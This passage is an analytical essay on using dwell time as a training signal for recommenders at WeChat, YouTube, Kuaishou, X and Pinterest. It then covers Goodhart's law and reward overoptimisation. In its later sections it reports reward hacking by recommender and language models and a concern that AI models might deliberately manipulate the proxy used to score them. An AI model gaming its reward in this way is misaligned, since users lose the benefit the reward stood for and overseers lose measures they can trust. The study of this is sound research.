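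Homma and colleagues then calculated two positions for each reader, one from their short visits and one from their longer visits. For 30.87% of readers, the two positions were in different groups. The paper's summary describes this as the effect of excluding short visits from readers' histories, but the calculation compares short visits with longer ones. Excluding short visits would probably move fewer readers to another group, because most of each history would stay the same.

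Some readers would also have changed groups by chance. The least active readers in the study had about 30 clicks, of which perhaps eight were short, and an average of eight headlines is unstable. The researchers did not split the histories at random to see how many readers would move by chance. But people's short visits do differ in subject from their long ones. Chance would move readers in every direction, and when the researchers removed short visits, 77.85% of readers moved the same way, towards politics and away from idols.

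Homma and colleagues did not ask readers whether they enjoyed those short visits. They inferred satisfaction from the fact that people with short visits kept using the app. But they included only people who used it on at least five days and opened at least 30 articles, so the sample left out anyone who found the articles disappointing and deleted the app after a day or two.

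## How search engines and recommenders learn from dwell time

A ranking program learns from past examples. Each example describes a person, an item and the circumstances in which the person saw it, along with a number, called the target, that the program learns to predict. To rank new items, the program predicts the target for each and puts the highest first. Engineers who want it to learn from dwell time must decide how to turn the length of a visit into a target. They can record a 40-second visit as a yes, keep it as 40, or convert it to a score that depends on other visits, and each choice favours different items.

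### Long visits as a yes or a no

The simplest target is a threshold label:

y = 1 if T ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

In web search, the customary threshold θ is 30 seconds. The program outputs p, its estimate of the probability that y is 1, and training adjusts the program to reduce the log loss,

−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)].

The training loss is small when p, the predicted probability of a long visit, is near 1 for long visits and near 0 for the rest. A search engine that ranks by p moves up results that are likely to lead to a long visit. If engineers also label unclicked results as 0, p combines the chance of a click with the chance that the visit will be long. LinkedIn's "long dwell" label is a target of this kind.

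A 30-second threshold discards most of the measurement, since visits of 31 seconds and 31 minutes both count as 1. One advantage is that a window left open overnight counts no more than an ordinary visit. Another is that the system has no incentive to stretch a visit from one minute to ten, although it still has a strong incentive to stretch one from 29 seconds to 31.

### Valid reads on WeChat

Engineers can also score a visit against others of its kind, as the Yahoo researchers did with their normalised dwell time. Because a few visits are extremely long, it helps to take logarithms first:

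z = (ln T − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln T for visits of the same kind, such as those on phones. A visit with z = 0 is typical of its kind, whatever its length in seconds.

*Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used the spread of dwell times to set limits for Top Stories, an article recommender in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The logarithms of the dwell times roughly followed a bell curve centered at about 55 seconds, with one standard deviation below the mean at about 15 seconds and one above at about 200.

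They made three assumptions about what a visit is worth:

- The same dwell time is roughly equal evidence of interest for every person and item, because time costs everyone alike.
- People need a minimum time on an item before they get any information from it.
- Once a visit is long, each further second brings less information.

The first is an argument against adjusting for each reader's usual pace. White and Kelly's results partly support it, since adjusting the dwell-time threshold to the task helped but adjusting it to the person did not.

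Xie and colleagues then defined a "valid read" as a click that meets at least one of these conditions:

- The visit lasted more than about 15 seconds.
- The user had clicked fewer than seven items in the past week.
- The visit was longer than the shortest tenth of visits to the same item.

They excluded every visit under 5 seconds. About 86% of clicks in their dataset were valid reads. The second condition keeps a six-second visit by an occasional user because the system has little else to learn from about that person, not because the visit indicates satisfaction.

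Each valid read also gets a weight that depends on its length:

w(T) = 2.319 / (1 + exp(−(T − 15) / 20)) − 0.744.

| Dwell time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.13 |
| 15 s | 0.42 |
| 30 s | 0.83 |
| 60 s | 1.35 |
| 200 s | 1.57 |
| 600 s | 1.57 |

The curve is steepest at 15 seconds, where distinguishing a valid read from a failed click matters most. It is almost flat after two minutes, so a ten-minute visit counts for no more than a 200-second one.

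The model has two outputs that both predict whether an article will get a valid read, one of which is trained on the weighted examples. WeChat ranks articles by the sum of the two outputs.

In a seven-day test on nearly 5 million users, training on valid reads raised the click rate by 1.910%, and adding the weights brought the gain to 2.577%. The longest visits became shorter and the short ones longer, and total dwell time fell. Xie and colleagues call this fall inevitable and accept it because they think a recommender should help people get useful information efficiently instead of pursuing more clicks or dwell time. But they judged the system by clicks and by how many articles people saw, and did not ask readers whether they were better informed.

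The test also showed that the model that does best on logged data can do worse in live use. A model trained only on clicks was the best at predicting clicks in the logged data, but the model trained on weighted valid reads got more clicks when the models chose what people saw.

### Expected watch time

YouTube moved from counting views to counting watch time in 2012. One reason to prefer time as a measure is that people also value things they don't react to. In *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, Blank and Xu (2016) reported that Facebook's users wanted to see some stories even though they did not click Like or comment on them, such as articles about serious current events.

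If a recommender is designed to maximize total watch time, the natural target to predict is the expected watch time per showing. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) describes how Covington, Adams and Sargin estimated this at YouTube in 2016 with a single model. They used logistic regression, which normally estimates the probability of an outcome such as a click, but gave the showings unequal weights. A showing that led to a click was weighted by the number of seconds the person watched, and a showing without a click had a weight of one.

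To see what this model learns, suppose YouTube shows a video N times to similar people in similar circumstances. Of these, k people click, and the i-th of them watches for Tᵢ seconds. If the model outputs the same p for all N showings, its total loss is

L(p) = −(ΣTᵢ) · log p − (N − k) · log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where

ΣTᵢ / p = (N − k) / (1 − p), or p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k).

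The left side of the second equation is the odds. Now write E for the expected watch time per showing, ΣTᵢ / N, and c for the click rate, k / N. Dividing the top and bottom of the right side by N gives

odds = E / (1 − c).

When the click rate c is low, 1 − c is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time. Zhan and colleagues put YouTube's click rate at around 1%. If 10 people in 1,000 click and each watches for 200 seconds, the expected watch time is 2,000 / 1,000 = 2 seconds per showing, and the odds are 2,000 / 990 = 2.02. The model's p is then 0.67, although only 1% of people clicked, so p is no longer the probability of a click.

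The approximation gets worse as the click rate rises, and the error favours items that attract more clicks. Take the two articles from the news app again, but let article A's readers stay for 110 seconds instead of 90:

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 10% | 30% |
| Mean time after a click | 110 s | 35 s |
| Expected time per showing | 11 s | 10.5 s |
| Odds | 11 / 0.9 = 12.2 | 10.5 / 0.7 = 15 |

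Users spend more time on A per showing, but a system that ranks by the odds puts B first. If B gets its clicks from a teasing headline, the error rewards the headline a second time. Engineers can remove the error by predicting the click rate, c, separately and multiplying the odds by 1 − c.

The method needs more changes on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app where videos fill the screen and play automatically, so there is no click to separate positive examples from negative ones. Zhan and colleagues instead counted a view as positive if it lasted longer than 60% of all views. With 40% of examples positive, the odds are 67% too high, so they multiplied the odds by the predicted chance of a negative. The corrected figure still omits the time people spent on the other 60% of views, because the sum ΣTᵢ includes only positive ones.

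Other systems predict clicks and dwell time as separate outputs of one model, but what the model learns about clicks can distort its predictions of dwell time. *ORCA* (2025) describes a way to weaken that influence, which improved measures of dwell-time prediction by 10.6% on average without making click predictions worse.

### Longer videos collect more seconds

A system trained on watch time will count a ten-minute video abandoned after one minute as a greater success than a 15-second video watched to the end, because the first viewer spent four times as long watching. This effect is called duration bias. Zhan and colleagues found that watch time rose with video length in more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou. Over 11 months, the app's recommendations also shifted towards longer videos.

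The shift toward long videos can reinforce itself. As the app shows them more often, it has more examples of them to learn from, and weighted regression gives each of those examples a larger weight.

Zhan and colleagues separate two effects of length. Longer videos do hold people for longer when they are equally interesting, and a good prediction should include that. But length also influences which videos the system shows, and therefore what it learns from, and this is the effect they wanted to remove. Their method has four steps:

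1. Sort past views by the length of the video and split them into groups of equal size.
2. Within each group, replace the watch time with its rank, meaning the share of views in the group that lasted no longer.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict this rank.
4. For a new video, predict the rank, then look up the watch time that has this rank in the video's group.

Here is how this works with two groups of five past views:

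| Length of video | Watch times in past views |
|---|---|
| About 20 seconds | 4, 8, 12, 18 and 20 s |
| About 5 minutes | 5, 15, 40, 90 and 200 s |

Watching 18 seconds of a short video gives a rank of 4/5, or 0.8. Watching 40 seconds of a long one gives 3/5, or 0.6. The short video did better for its length, even though the long one was watched for more seconds.

However, the fourth step turns ranks back into seconds. If the model predicts a rank of 0.8 for a new short video and 0.6 for a new long one, these become 18 and 40 seconds, which puts the long video ahead again. The method makes the predictions more accurate, but a platform that ranks by predicted seconds still favors longer videos.

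Zhan and colleagues tested the method on logged data by checking how often it correctly predicted which of two views had lasted longer. A model that predicted seconds directly scored 0.684. Predicting ranks without splitting the views by length raised this to 0.708, and splitting them into 30 groups raised it to 0.715. Most of the improvement in this score therefore came from predicting ranks instead of seconds, and the rest from correcting for length. With 50 or 100 groups, the score fell slightly because each group had fewer views.

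They then ran a 24-hour live test, with 5% of Kuaishou's users in each group. Total watch time was 0.746% higher than with the model that predicted seconds directly. A typical improvement in this business is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The researchers had worried that long videos were crowding out ones that suited people better, but watch time was their main measure of success, so the test can't show whether people got videos they preferred.

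Correcting dwell time for video length cannot show whether a viewer liked a short video, because someone who loves a ten-second clip and someone who merely sits through it both watch for ten seconds.

### Time as a reward at Kuaishou

In 2025 Kuaishou began to replace its chain of ranking programs with OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates words. *OneRec* (2025) reports that, in a test on 1% of main traffic, the model raised total watch time by 1.68% and average view length by 6.56%, and presents these gains as evidence of much better recommendations.

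The next version used reinforcement learning. The model proposes videos, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to propose the kind that earned high rewards.

In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the reward is a "P-Score" from a second neural network, which predicts how a person will respond to a video. The network learns one score, p, from several yes-or-no labels at once, such as whether the person watched the video, watched it for a long time, or liked it. Its loss is

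Σⱼ wⱼ · [−yⱼ · log p − (1 − yⱼ) · log(1 − p)],

where yⱼ is the j-th label and wⱼ its weight. The report offers the score as an alternative to adding up separate predictions with hand-tuned weights. But for fixed weights, the loss is lowest when

p = Σⱼ wⱼ · P(yⱼ = 1) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

which is a weighted average of the probabilities. The probabilities differ from user to user, but the engineers still decide how many likes a long view is worth.

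Before using the P-Score, the team tried a simpler reward, the predicted probability that the person would watch the video. When the model generated 128 candidates per request, watch time was 5.22% higher than under Kuaishou's older system, but people viewed 15.06% fewer videos. Reinforcement learning caused only part of this change, because OneRec without it had already raised watch time by 4.61% and cut views by 12.75%. In another comparison, training the model on its own latest proposals raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributed this to "slight reward hacking", meaning the model had learned to score well on an imperfect reward without a matching benefit. With the P-Score as the reward, watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed all rose a little.

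The P-Score needed a correction too. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, which mostly clip and repost other material. The team reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share went above a chosen limit, and their exposure fell by 9.59%. Watch time stayed stable, which suggests that people had been watching the farms' videos for about as long as the ones that replaced them, and that a reward based on watch time alone would not have penalized them.

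*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on actual play time instead of a network's prediction. The system compares each play with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length:

q = (earlier plays that lasted no longer than this one) / (all earlier plays in the same length group).

The length groups widen as videos get longer. For example, one group covers 16 to 32 seconds and the next covers 32 to 64. Plays whose q is in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, unless the user gave negative feedback. A "dislike" gets −1, and all other plays get 0.

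Unlike Zhan and colleagues, the OneRec team never converts the rank back into seconds, so a video can't earn a higher reward merely by being long. But because ranks are relative, they don't necessarily fall when the whole feed gets worse. A user who finds everything in the feed dull will still watch some videos longer than others, and the system will reward those.

The team compared this reward with the older one that combined several behaviours. These are the changes in Kuaishou's main app relative to the first version of OneRec:

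| | Combined reward | Play-time reward |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% |

Both columns include the benefit of a new model design, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone. The two rewards led to almost the same time in the app, which alone would have given little reason to choose between them, but to very different amounts of commenting and sharing.

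The results also depended on which system's recommendations the training data came from. When the model learned only from plays that the older system had recommended, watch time rose by 1.054% but comments fell by 4.982%. When the data also included plays that OneRec had recommended, watch time rose by 0.648% and comments by 6.392%.

The team's main measures in the final test were time in the app and seven-day "lifetime", a measure of retention. Over one week, time in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on its Lite version, while lifetime rose by 0.069% and 0.034%. In a separate test where the new model handled every request, views of "cold-start" videos, those too new to have much of a record, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The play-time reward does not include any value for trying out a new video that might help the app later.

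*RECAP* (July 2026), which describes written profiles of users' interests as an extra input for Kuaishou's overseas app, still used time in the app as the measure of success. Average usage time rose by 0.139% in its seven-day live test.

### A small weight on X

X's "For You" feed adds up many predictions about each post. X (2026) published code for the feed, which uses a model based on Grok, its parent company's language model. The score has the form

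score = Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ,

where each pⱼ is a prediction about one viewer and one post. Lines of the code on skills.sh include two terms for dwell time, one for whether the viewer will dwell on the post and one for how long. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer examined the code with the help of AI, gives these weights:

| Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Viewer likes the post | 0.5 |
| Viewer replies | 5 |
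| Viewer copies the link | 20 |
| Viewer reports the post | −234 |
| Viewer dwells on the post (yes or no) | 0 |
| Each second of dwell time | 0.004 |

By these figures, 125 seconds of dwell time add as much to a post's score as a like that is certain to happen. Likes are rarely certain, so dwell time can add more to the score than they do. If the model predicts 10 seconds of dwell time and a 2% chance of a like, dwell time adds 0.04 and the like adds 0.01. This comparison relies on the blog's statement that the model predicts dwell time in seconds. If it predicted milliseconds, the same weight would make dwell time count a thousand times as much.

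Twitter (now X) appeared not to use predicted dwell time in the formula it published in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this because rewarding such involuntary behaviour would spread trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never share. Giving dwell time a low weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The formula also doesn't show which outcome X uses to judge whether a change of weights has worked.

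### Very short visits as a warning on Pinterest

Pinterest uses dwell time mainly to identify failures. Its users browse images called Pins, tap one to see it close up, and can then explore related Pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted to recommend Pins that would bring people back on later days. Return visits are too rare and delayed to train on directly, so the researchers looked for earlier behaviour that predicted them.

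Researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict who would use it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% did. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Clicking on Pins also looked like a good sign at first, because people who browse a lot also click a lot, but it became a bad one after the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen.

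Pinterest users' median return was about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not evidence that longer sessions cause earlier returns, and people who like Pinterest would probably both stay longer and come back sooner.

One of their rewards gives a Pin credit for what the person does later in the session:

R = Σᵢ γ^(i−1) · rᵢ,

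where rᵢ is the value of the i-th later action, such as a save or a download, and γ is at most 1, so that later actions can count for less. If γ is 0.9 and each action is worth 1, a save at the first step and a download at the third give the Pin 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

Another reward, which is negative, uses dwell time to penalise a Pin when someone leaves the close-up almost at once and then does nothing of value. Wang and colleagues first set the limit at one second for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over time engagement and retention worsened among people outside Pinterest's core users. They then kept one second for core users and used half a second for everyone else, because the chance of a later action rose sharply at different dwell times for the two groups. For close-ups among related Pins, which last longer, they chose two seconds.

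The ranking model predicts each of these outcomes separately and takes a weighted sum of the predictions, with negative weights for the penalties. Pinterest chooses the weights so that immediate engagement stays level while measures of retention improve.

In a month-long test of the penalty with separate limits, total time spent rose by 0.35% and "successful sessions" by 0.16%, while people hid and reported fewer Pins. A session is successful if it includes at least one action from a list that covers saves, searches, downloads and close-ups. A single close-up of less than half a second is therefore enough, even though the new reward penalises such short close-ups.

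## Why a valid measure can fail once a system is trained to raise it

Each of these companies picked a reward, such as valid reads or play time, and trained a policy (a rule for choosing what to show) to increase it. Overoptimisation means raising a proxy so far that what it stands for levels off or falls.

A correlation between dwell time and satisfaction in an old log describes the mix of items the old policy chose. A policy trained to raise dwell time will choose a different mix, and a type of article that was too rare to affect the old correlation can come to fill the feed.

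### Tilting a policy towards time

Let Tᵢ be the average time people spend on item i, Sᵢ their average satisfaction with it, and p₀(i) the share of showings that the old policy gave it. One way to favour time is to multiply each share by exp(βTᵢ) and rescale:

p(i) = p₀(i) · exp(βTᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ p₀(j) · exp(βTⱼ).

β is the strength of the optimisation. At β = 0 the items' shares stay the same, and at β = 1, with time in minutes, an extra minute multiplies an item's share by about 2.7 relative to the others.

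The formula is also the solution to a common training problem, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

E[T] − (1/β) · KL(p, p₀), where KL(p, p₀) = Σᵢ p(i) · log(p(i) / p₀(i)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and grows as the new one concentrates on items that the old one rarely showed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this set-up to study why language models trained on people's judgements come to agree with users too readily. To see why the tilted policy p is the solution, take logarithms of its definition and solve for Tᵢ. Substituting the result into the objective shows that any policy q scores

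(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(q, p).

Only the second term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p.

What happens to satisfaction as β rises has an exact answer:

dE[S]/dβ = Cov(T, S),

where the covariance is the one under the current policy, p. The proof is short. Write wᵢ = p₀(i) · exp(βTᵢ), so that E[S] = ΣwᵢSᵢ / Σwᵢ. Each wᵢ grows at the rate Tᵢwᵢ, so the quotient rule gives

dE[S]/dβ = ΣTᵢwᵢSᵢ / Z − (ΣwᵢSᵢ / Z) · (ΣTᵢwᵢ / Z) = E[TS] − E[S] · E[T],

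which is the covariance of T and S. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any reward and any measurable behaviour. Putting T in place of S gives the variance of T, which is never negative, so mean time keeps rising for as long as the items differ in length.

Because covariance has the same sign as correlation, satisfaction rises while it is positively correlated with dwell time in what the system currently shows, and falls once that correlation is negative. The correlation in the old log indicates only whether satisfaction rises or falls at first.

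### An example with three kinds of article

A hypothetical feed has three kinds of article. People skip the first kind at once and get nothing from it. They spend two minutes on the second, which is useful, and rate it 2. They spend four minutes searching the third, which is padded, for an answer that isn't there, and rate it 0. The old policy shows the three kinds 60%, 38% and 2% of the time.

| β | Skipped | Useful | Padded | Mean time (minutes) | Mean satisfaction | Correlation |
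|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 18% | 63% | 18% | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 62% | 24% | 2.22 | 1.25 | −0.23 |
| 1.70 | 2% | 38% | 60% | 3.16 | 0.76 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 1% | 26% | 74% | 3.46 | 0.51 | −0.93 |

At first, the system mostly replaces skipped articles with useful ones, and people are better off. Once few skipped articles remain, it can increase reading time further only by replacing useful articles with padded ones. Satisfaction peaks at β = 0.85 and is back to its starting level by β = 1.70, although people now spend nearly four times as long reading. Reading time rises in every row, so an engineer who tracked only time would miss the decline in satisfaction.

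Shapira and colleagues also show that the total change in satisfaction is Cov(S, exp(βT)) / Z, with the covariance taken under the old policy. A company could therefore have predicted the fall by surveying people about the old feed. But the exponential makes the prediction depend heavily on rare items. At β = 2, each padded article counts about 55 times as much as a useful one. A survey of 500 showings would include about ten padded articles, and the prediction would depend mostly on people's answers about those ten. The calculation would also leave out any items that the old policy never showed.

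### When a little optimisation helps

Satisfaction rose by two-thirds in this example before it fell. It rose at first because, by the identity, its rate of change at β = 0 is the covariance in the old log, which is 0.88. Raising β to 0.1 should therefore add about 0.088 to satisfaction, and it actually adds 0.089. A positive correlation in old data is thus a good reason to raise β slightly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how large a step is safe. They define a proxy as something that correlates with the true goal under a starting policy, and speak of reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true goal worse off than under that policy. By this definition, the example feed is hacked only beyond β = 1.70, although satisfaction starts falling at 0.85. Their guarantee, in the terms used here, is

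(gain in satisfaction) / σ_S ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in time) / σ_T − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here r is the correlation between time and satisfaction under the old policy, and σ_S and σ_T are their standard deviations under it. The other term, χ² = Σ p(i)² / p₀(i) − 1, measures how far the new policy has moved, and grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare item becomes common. For the three kinds of article, the guarantee works out as follows:

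| β | Guaranteed mean satisfaction | Actual mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Satisfaction started at 0.76, so the first two steps are certain to help. The guarantee at β = 2 is below 0.76, so a careful engineer would not go that far. The calculation uses only a survey about the old feed and a count of what the new one shows, so nobody has to be surveyed again. It assumes that people's satisfaction with each article stays the same and that the new policy shows only articles the old one sometimes showed. A survey that missed the padded articles would also overstate r.

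The method of optimisation matters as well as its strength. Instead of tilting the shares, an app could draw N articles from the old policy and show the one people spend longest on. With N = 7, mean satisfaction in the example reaches 1.68, well above the maximum from tilting, because seven draws nearly always include something better than a skipped article but rarely include a padded one. Once N reaches 48, mean satisfaction is lower than at the start. At N = 128, the number of candidates OneRec generated per request in Kuaishou's test, it would be 0.15.

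*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares such selection to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who overestimated most. It calls the optimisation strength that gives the highest true reward the hacking threshold. When satisfaction rises with time and then falls, as it does here, mean satisfaction has at most one peak as optimisation gets stronger, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower one. The paper's algorithm for finding the peak needs examples with both a proxy score and a true score. For a feed, that means asking at least some people whether they were satisfied.

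### Four ways the connection breaks

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and all four can affect dwell time.

**Regressional** failure occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises it. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a page's usefulness and the logarithm of dwell time. If both follow bell curves, a page whose log time is two standard deviations above average is, on average, only 0.86 standard deviations above average in usefulness. The rest of the extra time comes from other causes, such as the effort the page demands. Choosing that page still helps, but by less than its time suggests. *Embedded Agency*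 (2019) treats this as the easiest kind to correct, since an analyst who knows how noisy the measure is can lower the estimate accordingly.

In an **extremal** failure, optimisation pushes a measure into a range where the old relationship doesn't hold. In Grinberg's news data, longer visits involved more reading only up to a point, so a system that selected the longest visits would end up with pages that people had left idle. The example feed also fails in this way.

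**Causal.** Time and satisfaction can rise together because both depend on a person's interest in the subject. Lengthening visits by other means doesn't change that interest. For example, server-side dwell time includes page loading time, so making pages load five seconds more slowly adds five seconds for every visitor who waits, without benefiting them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimising against it then produces longer answers of the same quality.

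The failure is **adversarial** when other people respond to the measure. If a feed rewards time, a recipe writer can put 800 words about a childhood holiday above the recipe. In the example feed at β = 1, two extra minutes give an article 7.4 times the share of the same article without them. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story about officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. Kuaishou had to lower the reward for content farms for a related reason. The tilting formula leaves out these responses because it assumes that articles don't change, and a small β gives no protection once writers have padded useful articles.

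Gao and colleagues also considered an AI model that deliberately manipulates the proxy used to score it. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### Very long visits

How badly a proxy fails can depend on its most extreme values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, a policy can score arbitrarily high on the proxy with almost no KL penalty, yet do no better than the starting policy on the true goal.

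This can happen because extreme items aren't very rare in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose 1/t² of items hold people for at least t minutes, and a system raises that share to 1/t. Those items then contribute at least one minute to the average visit. The table compares the penalty for this change with the penalty when the original share is e^(−t), which shrinks much faster as t grows.

| Minimum time (t) | New share | KL penalty, heavy tail | KL penalty, light tail |
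|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 0.144 | 0.675 |
| 100 minutes | 1% | 0.036 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.992 |

Because dwell times have a heavy tail, the easiest way for a system to gain a minute of dwell time is to look for items that people leave open for most of a day.

Dwell times have heavy tails. The Weibull curves that Liu and colleagues fitted are heavy-tailed whenever k is below 1, as it was on 98.5% of their pages. But a feed chooses items and cannot choose how long an individual visit lasts, so the relevant distribution is that of the average dwell time for each pairing of person and item it could make. That distribution may have a lighter tail, though the tail could still be heavy if some people reliably fall asleep with a certain kind of video playing.

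Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. WeChat's weights, which barely rise after two minutes, and threshold labels such as LinkedIn's "long dwell" are both bounded. But bounded rewards don't prevent every failure. In the example feed, no visit lasts longer than four minutes, and satisfaction still collapses.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit when the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a compatible result. Goodhart's law is weak when errors are bell-shaped, but if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language, and both appeared to have light tails, but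 they think independence fails in practice. It clearly fails for dwell time, where the extra minutes on a padded page come with low satisfaction.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers have measured the rise and fall of a true goal most closely in language models. Gao and colleagues let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

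R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is 37% of the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared. That paper found the same rise and fall with training methods that use no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results are better evidence for the shape than for this particular formula.

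More feedback allows more optimisation, but the gain grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, then recorded the highest gold score that could be reached by optimising against each one. The gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The square root fitted better than log M itself for larger reward models, but only slightly better for the smallest. In every case, the gain grew far more slowly than the amount of data.

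These results bear most directly on companies that train a model of satisfaction on survey answers. A model trained on few answers can be optimised only a little before the gains come mostly from its errors. Dwell time has a different problem, because even a billion more timed visits would only make its average more precise, not show whether people were satisfied. In both gold-model studies, the "true" score came from another model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

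Laidlaw and colleagues tried proxies in other settings. In a traffic simulator, the goal was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving the two go together. But the trained cars learned to block the motorway's entrance ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway speed along while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a simulator of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin. Higher scores on the true goal are better in this table, and the units differ between rows:

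| | Starting policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Diabetes care | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In all four, unrestrained training did much worse than no training, and training with a penalty did better than either. This is good evidence that an imperfect proxy can be useful. But the reported results use the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a designer who cannot measure the true goal would have to choose the strength some other way. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also reports that, across a wide range of environments and rewards, true performance often falls once optimization of the proxy passes a critical point.

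### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians study a version of this problem that occurs even without extreme optimisation. Deaths can take years to count, so a clinical trial may measure a surrogate instead, such as blood sugar. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack once seemed a good surrogate, because people who have them are more likely to die of heart disease. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats.

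In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers selected patients whose extra heartbeats could be suppressed with drugs, then randomly assigned them a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against extending the result to heart conditions the trial did not cover.

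*Criteria for surrogate end points* gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where a treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that even a strong positive correlation with the outcome does not make a good surrogate. The guarantees for small steps apply only to showing the same items in different proportions. They don't cover treatments such as adding autoplay or sending more notifications, and even a small change of this kind can harm users.

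*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, from the statistician VanderWeele, for judging the danger. They carry over to dwell time easily:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome directly? Autoplay may lengthen viewing and also cost people sleep.
- Could something else explain the association? People with a free evening may both stay longer and enjoy themselves more, whatever the feed shows them.
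- Could the treatment raise the surrogate in different people from those whom the surrogate helps? Longer visits may mean satisfaction for hobbyists, while a redesign lengthens only the visits of people looking for a train time.

Averages can hide individuals whom a treatment harms while improving their surrogate measure. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues that puts bounds on how many such individuals there could be.

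Improving a surrogate measure sometimes improves the outcome it stands in for. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of Jardiance, a diabetes drug that US regulators approved because it lowered blood sugar. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. But aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, cleared plaque from the brain and did not help patients, and its maker withdrew it.

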